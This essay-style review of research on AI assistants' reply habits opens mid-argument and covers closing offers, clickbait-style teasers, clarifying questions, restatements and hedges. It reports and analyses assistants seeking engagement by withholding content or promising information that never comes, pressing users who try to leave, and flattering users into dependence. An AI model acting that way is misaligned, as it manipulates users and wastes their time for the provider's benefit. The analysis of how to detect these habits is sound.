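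The overall ranking of models barely changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did the judging, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the two lowest rates every time. But a single model's hook rate depends heavily on which model judges it, and it counts polite farewells along with teasers. A separate rate for each of the eight kinds of hook would help test for engagement-seeking. The researchers could also give the judge matched replies that end with a teaser, an appropriate offer, a necessary question or no addition, and publish how often it flags each.

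EUDAIMONIA's researchers describe hooks as a behaviour linked to risk and don't claim to have found a motive.

### The commercial argument

Many people infer engagement-seeking from the business model. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, a trade report from March 2026, describes complaints about how ChatGPT ends its responses. One response ended by mentioning a "very specific mistake" hairdressers make with a particular haircut, without saying what it was. The report presents such endings as a way to increase engagement. It cites data suggesting that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day, and argues that better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers.

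Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Closing offers lead people to send more messages or come back more often.
2. That extra use makes money for the provider.
3. The provider acted on this incentive when it trained the model or chose which one to launch.
4. No other explanation accounts for the offers equally well.

The goodbye experiments make it plausible that closing lines can lengthen use, but they tested guilt and cliffhangers in companion chats. A plain offer of recipes is easier to ignore. Some offers could even shorten use, if the user replies "yes, please" instead of sending three messages to work out what to ask for.

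The usual objection to the claim that longer conversations earn providers more money is that every message adds to the provider's computing costs, while a subscriber pays the same amount however much they write. For illustration, suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. A subscriber who sends 300 messages leaves the company $17, and one who sends 600 leaves it $14. If the company cared only about this month's profit, it should want short conversations.

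Subscribers can cancel, however. If 90% of them renew each month, the average subscription lasts ten months and brings in $170 after computing costs. If heavier use raised the renewal rate to 92%, the average subscription would last 12.5 months and bring in $175, even with twice as many messages. A small improvement in renewal can therefore pay for a lot of computing. This only works if the extra messages cause people to renew, and a subscriber who feels strung along by teasers might cancel sooner.

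On a free plan with ads, a provider gains from an extra message whenever the ads it brings earn more than the computing costs. The incentive to prolong conversations is therefore probably strongest for people who pay nothing. If a developer had acted on this incentive, its assistant might make more offers of further help on the free plan than on the paid one. Outsiders could check this by comparing the two plans, but they would need to make sure that both used the same model, because free plans often use a cheaper one.

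A company's incentive to increase engagement is not evidence that it acted on that incentive. An assistant's habit may increase engagement but come only from conversational custom. OpenAI has publicly committed not to optimise for time that doesn't benefit users, though critics can reasonably doubt that this commitment settles the matter.

MediaCat suggests another explanation: ChatGPT may have come to use more teasers because people in testing asked more follow-up questions when they saw them, rather than because the company introduced the teasers itself. If so, the teasers would still be engagement-seeking, because training on a signal of continued use would have shaped the behaviour, even if the company didn't intend it.

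MediaCat also links the increase to the launch of GPT-5.4 that month. The timing is weak evidence, because GPT-5.2 was already writing similar endings.

The weakest premise is that nothing else explains the offers. Service staff make them, raters may like them, and developers can request them in a written guideline. When several causes would produce the same behaviour, seeing it does little to tell them apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, you see a 20% chance that a company rewarded longer use in training. If 95% of assistants trained that way would make closing offers, but so would 80% of the others, seeing offers should raise your estimate only to 23%.

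If half of the assistants trained to prolong use wrote teasers, compared with one in ten of the others, seeing teasers should raise your estimate that an assistant was trained this way from 20% to 56%. A sign is useful if it would be much rarer without an engagement signal.

### Signs that could tell the causes apart

Withheld content, as in a teaser, is the most promising sign of engagement-seeking, because raters seem unlikely to prefer an answer they notice is incomplete.

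They may not notice, however, and the web is full of headlines written in the same style. Some of the users in MediaCat's report complained that the promised information never came or didn't exist. If it didn't exist, the model had written a teaser without having anything to withhold. That could happen if it was copying clickbait, but a reward for longer conversations would favour an empty promise just as much as a real one.

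Researchers could test this by asking for the eggshell trick in the next message and, in a separate conversation, asking for a complete answer from the start. If the model gives the same good trick both times, it could have included it in its original answer. If it invents a different trick each time, its original offer probably didn't refer to a specific one.

Offers after a goodbye are also a good sign of engagement-seeking, because the user has asked for nothing and is leaving, so the offer is unlikely to meet a need. However, a model that has learned to end every reply with an offer will also do so after "Thanks, bye!" The test is therefore whether offers are more common after farewells than after other messages. A fixed habit should produce them about as often in both cases, while imitation of good service staff should produce fewer after a farewell. If offers become more frequent or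 more insistent when the user tries to leave, as they did in many of the companion apps, engagement-seeking is a more likely explanation.

The programming interface, or API, gives software developers access to a model without the consumer app. Developers usually pay according to how much text the model processes, so the provider has a direct reason to want more of it. A model may also be trained once and sold in both places, in which case a habit that the company rewarded for the app's sake would also appear in the API. Offers that appear in the API may therefore still be engagement-seeking, though some people argue that a company has no reason to seek engagement there.

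Testing through the API can rule out the app's system prompt as the cause of engagement-seeking. EUDAIMONIA sent each model the user's message with no system prompt, so the hooks it found can't have come from instructions in a consumer product. If an assistant makes offers in its app but not through the API, and the model is the same, the app's instructions are the likely cause.

Such a comparison needs the same requests in both places. In GPT-5.4's answers to 383 purchase-related prompts, Tannenbaum found phrases such as "if you'd like" or "I can help" at a rate of 4.31%, with each prompt weighted equally. That seems low for a model that was new when people were complaining about teasers. But the search covered a short list of phrases, and the prompts came from companies monitoring how often AI answers mention their brands. The same prompts in the ChatGPT app might have produced a similar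 figure.

| Observation | More likely with an engagement signal? | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A plain offer after most answers | Barely | Service talk, raters, written guidelines |
| A teaser that withholds a short, real answer | Yes | Imitation of clickbait, inattentive raters |
| Offers at the same rate after a goodbye | Slightly | A habit of ending every reply that way |
| More insistent offers after a goodbye | Yes | A character's instructions, imitation of fiction |
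| Offers in the app but not in the API | Only if the models differ | The app's system prompt |

Outsiders could test for all these signs in one experiment. They would send a model the same requests with and without a system prompt, follow some answers with a goodbye, and record whether the model's offers held back something it could have already supplied. Teasers that became more common as the user tried to leave, even without a system prompt, would be hard to explain as good service. The developer would then have a strong reason to publish what its reward signals had scored.

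## Experiments on users: which habits help

Knowing how an assistant acquired a habit doesn't show whether the habit helps anyone. An offer of more help could lead a cook to a good recipe or waste the cook's time, whether a company trained it to prolong conversations or the assistant copied it from shop staff. Researchers can find out whether a habit helps by giving some people replies with it and others replies without it, then measuring how well each group does. Asking people which replies they liked is easier but can give the wrong answer.

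### When people prefer the less useful reply

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with an assistant that either took their side or didn't.

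The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants reported | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

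Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of each gap came from affirmation and how much from criticism. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who felt vindicated may have been right. The imagined conflicts are clearer, since outsiders had already judged them. People in those experiments gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less likely to put things right, so a developer that trained on those ratings would be rewarding the worse advice.

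Affirmation is a different habit from offering, restating or hedging, but the experiments on it show that all four need careful testing. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of replies separately from what they endorsed, writing some in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

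Tone may matter more when people are looking up facts. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong, even though 87% used a fact-checking tool at least once. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Warmth can also change the answers. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which five models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than before. A fair test of tone therefore has to keep the information in the replies the same.

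### Offering a fact or just giving it

The most direct comparison between offering extra information and simply giving it is in *Redefining Proactivity for Information Seeking Dialogue* (2024), by Lee, Kim and colleagues, who worked mostly at Amazon. They studied short factual questions, such as who played Mantis in the second *Guardians of the Galaxy* film. A plain reply names the actor, Pom Klementieff. A second version adds that she trained at a drama school in Paris. A third instead ends with "Would you like to know where she received her dramatic training?"

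The third version is close to a teaser, and it doesn't save space. The question takes 11 words, while "She trained at the Cours Florent drama school in Paris" takes ten.

Lee and colleagues ran 50 test conversations. When the assistant gave plain answers, about 94% of the conversations ended after one turn. That share fell to 34% when it added a fact and to 22% when it asked a follow-up question. Conversations lasted 3.2 turns on average with added facts and 3.9 with questions.

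A language model played the user in all of these conversations. In the researchers' examples, a simulated user responds to a good offer with "Wow, that's interesting! Thanks!" Real users are less cooperative, and in the WildChat logs they ignored about a quarter of assistants' proposals.

The measure is a bigger problem than the simulation. Lee and colleagues wanted to sustain conversations, so they counted a longer one as a success. But anyone who wants the withheld fact has to take another turn to ask for it, so the measure favors the question. An assistant could raise its score the same way by giving only half of any answer. The researchers also left accuracy out of their definition of a good reply, and they acknowledged that not every turn in a real conversation would call for an extra.

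No published experiment appears to have given real users the same answers with and without a plain closing offer and measured whether they got more done. The nearest evidence comes from other settings. When users said goodbye to companion apps, manipulative replies kept them talking but annoyed them. The American doctors' "something else" question reduced unmet concerns, but it was an open invitation near the start of an appointment. Neither finding shows how users are affected when an assistant ends an answer by offering something they didn't ask for, such as recipes when they only wanted a cooking time.

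### Rewarding a reply for where it leads

There is better evidence about questions that an assistant asks in the middle of a long task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small model to choose replies by their effect on the rest of the conversation. For each candidate reply, a second model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The score of the reply was the average, over several such continuations, of:

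task success − reading cost + interactivity

The measure of task success depends on the task. For coding, it is whether the finished code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A third model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

The interactivity term is a little worrying because it rewards a conversation for seeming engaging. The penalty for each extra word the user has to read counteracts this. A developer that kept the interactivity term but dropped the penalty could easily train an assistant to ask pointless questions.

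In one coding example, a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The user objects, and the corrected version still fails. CollabLLM first asks which tool to use and how to handle errors, then writes code that passes every test. A judge that saw only the first replies preferred the faulty code because it looked more complete, but the questions scored much higher on the forward-looking measure.

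The researchers then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, assigned at random. The assistants were the original model, the same model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time.

CollabLLM users also spent 15.6% less time than those whose assistant had only been prompted to ask questions. Together, the two figures imply that the prompted assistant took people about 6% longer than the original. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". Adding "ask follow-up questions" to a system prompt could therefore slow users down, while training based on results can teach a model to ask more useful questions.

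The satisfaction figure and the participants' ratings of their own documents both have the weakness that Cheng and colleagues exposed. The time saved is firmer evidence. But every participant had to take at least eight turns, so the study can't show how the assistant would respond to someone who wanted one quick answer.

Another of the researchers' tests suggests that such a person might find it tiresome. They took a version of CollabLLM trained on coding and gave it questions about short passages, some ambiguous and some clear.

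| Model | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a clear question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

The assistant asked questions far more often when it needed to, but it also asked unnecessary ones nearly three times as often. Asking is useful in a half-hour writing session, but the assistant had also started doing it when the user's question needed only an answer.

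### When a clarifying question makes people less careful

Even a good question can have a hidden drawback. *Is That Clear?* reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or arranging a dinner. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and half got a reply straight away. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and respected their answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

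| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The people who had answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group's replies followed preferences picked at random. But this doesn't explain why only 23% of those who had answered questions named the broken requirement when it concerned a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it concerned a part the assistant hadn't asked about. They seem to have assumed that the assistant had got the lock's installation right because they had discussed it.

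In this experiment, the questions couldn't prevent mistakes, because the researchers had written the faulty replies in advance. In real use, a good question should make mistakes rarer. If 20% of replies are faulty and people accept 39% of those, they end up with a faulty plan 7.8% of the time. If questions raise acceptance to 52%, the share of faulty replies has to fall to 15% to keep that figure at 7.8%. Questions would therefore have to prevent more than a quarter of mistakes to leave users with fewer faulty plans, at least if people accepted faulty replies at the rates seen here.

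### Restatements that show what the assistant understood

A restatement can help people catch a mistake if it contains something they can recognise as wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI partner which pieces to place. The AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target, and the person can't see which pieces it picks. If the person asks for "the pink spiral" and there are two, the AI has to guess.

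In recorded games, the AI often just repeated the person's vague description after placing a piece. The researchers showed 210 people some of these moves from the instructing person's side. With the original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and told right placements from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. AUC is the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen right placement above a randomly chosen wrong one.

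The researchers then added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed, which took about five more words, and a hedge whenever the piece was wrong. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of the right ones. Both additions helped, but the hedge helped more. However, the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed the hedges, so the result shows the most a hedge could help, and a real assistant would achieve less. Participants also judged recordings, so they didn't have to spend time fixing the mistakes they spotted.

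A description this precise works because the person already knows which piece they meant. With most requests, the person also knows what they want. A complete beginner who can't judge whether ten minutes is right for a hard yolk still knows whether they wanted a hard yolk, so they could correct the assistant if it restated that part wrongly.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A restatement also makes a reply longer, and length affects how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model had correctly answered questions from school and professional exams and trivia quizzes. The models, including GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4o, gave a long explanation, a short one or only a statement of how sure they were. For GPT-3.5, these were typically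 115, 34 and 9 words long.

People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra words didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In one of the published examples, a model answers a question about two colliding carts, explains the answer, then repeats it, much like the closing summary in the egg reply. Steyvers and colleagues didn't separate new reasons from repetition, so we don't know whether the physics or the repeated answer raised people's confidence. They also didn't test what people learned. A student may need the long explanation to answer the next question alone, even if it doesn't help them judge this answer.

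No experiment seems to have tested closing summaries on their own yet. A useful one would give people a page of instructions with and without a summary, then measure how many steps they carried out correctly and how long they took.

### Hedges change what people do

People respond strongly to small changes in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on it 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", but 92% of the time after "I'm quite sure it's". A hedge can therefore help or harm users a lot, depending on whether the answer it accompanies is wrong or right.

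Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges improve people's answers. They asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, most with the help of an invented AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some participants, half of the AI's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". These people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the two kinds differ, but the study offers no clear evidence that impersonal hedges such as "Cooking times can vary" help.

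The hedges in this experiment carried no information, because the researchers placed them at random. They could still help by prompting people to check, since half of the AI's answers were wrong and participants were free to consult any source. If an assistant that is right 95% of the time hedged at random, it would cast doubt on 19 right answers for every wrong one, and people would soon learn to ignore the hedges or waste time checking.

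Hedges should do better when they match the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by selecting cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence in its answer. In those cases, people's trust tracked the model's accuracy more closely, but they did no better at answering the exam questions themselves. Most knew little about the subjects and had only their own knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

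The two experiments differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense that a warning helps most when people can act on it. A patient told to "check this dose with a pharmacist" knows where to go next, unlike one told "I'm not completely sure."

### Whether hedges follow real doubt

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often its other answers contradicted the statement. They checked whether each hedge consistently reflected a similar level of confidence. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people, but readers could still learn what the word meant if the model used it consistently.

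The models' use of hedges was fairly consistent within one kind of task but less so between tasks. For GPT-5, the usual confidence behind a hedge was off by an average of 11 percentage points on similar questions and 26 points on questions of another kind. Different hedges also tended to reflect similar levels of confidence. For most models, the expressions ranked in much the same order from task to task, but largely because unhedged statements kept their place. Without these, the consistency of one model's ranking fell from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 means an identical order. A reader may therefore learn something from whether a model hedges at all, but much less from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

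Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, so hedges that appear unprompted may be less informative. They also measured whether a model's answers were consistent rather than whether they were true, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time would count as confident.

Studies comparing models' confidence with their accuracy give mixed results. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 models that are now old gave an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, confidence was also only weakly linked to accuracy, and the link was not significant even for ChatGPT-5. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, models' confidence judgements were about as accurate as people's, though both tended to be overconfident.

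These studies used numbers, which may differ from the hedges a model writes in ordinary prose. Poelitz and colleagues tested how hedges based on a model's own uncertainty affect people's decisions. They substituted these for the perfectly placed hedges in the puzzle, but the new hedges flagged wrong moves only slightly better than chance. People took them seriously but made no better decisions, and the researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good.

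### What depends on the task and the user

An early question is more useful in a long task than in a short one. If an assistant asks one question before it writes a ten-page report, the answer can improve every page. Before a one-line answer, the same question may take the user more time than correcting a wrong guess in a few words. That is probably why CollabLLM's questions saved time in the writing study, and why they would annoy someone who needs a quick answer while cooking.

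Experts and novices need different help from the same reply. An expert can judge a hedged claim from their own knowledge, while a novice needs a source or another way to check it. Novices may also be easier to impress with a long explanation. These are inferences, because none of the experiments compared the two groups directly. A precise restatement of the request should help both, since both know what they wanted.

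| Habit | When it helps | When it costs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain follow-up offer | Probably when the user has a related need they haven't mentioned | When the assistant could give the fact in as few words | Weak, with simulated users or other settings |
| Question before or during a task | Long writing or coding tasks with unstated preferences | Short, clear requests, and replies the user ought to check | Moderate, from two randomised studies |
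| Restatement of the request | When it shows a specific interpretation the user can correct | When it echoes a vague request | Moderate, from one study of recorded moves |
| Longer explanation | Possibly when the user wants to learn | When it makes a wrong answer more convincing | Moderate for the cost, untested for learning |
| Closing summary | Possibly after long instructions | When it repeats a short answer | Almost none |
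| Hedge | When it marks answers likely to be wrong and the user can check them | When it is misplaced, or the user has no way to check | Good that hedges change reliance, weak that assistants place them well |
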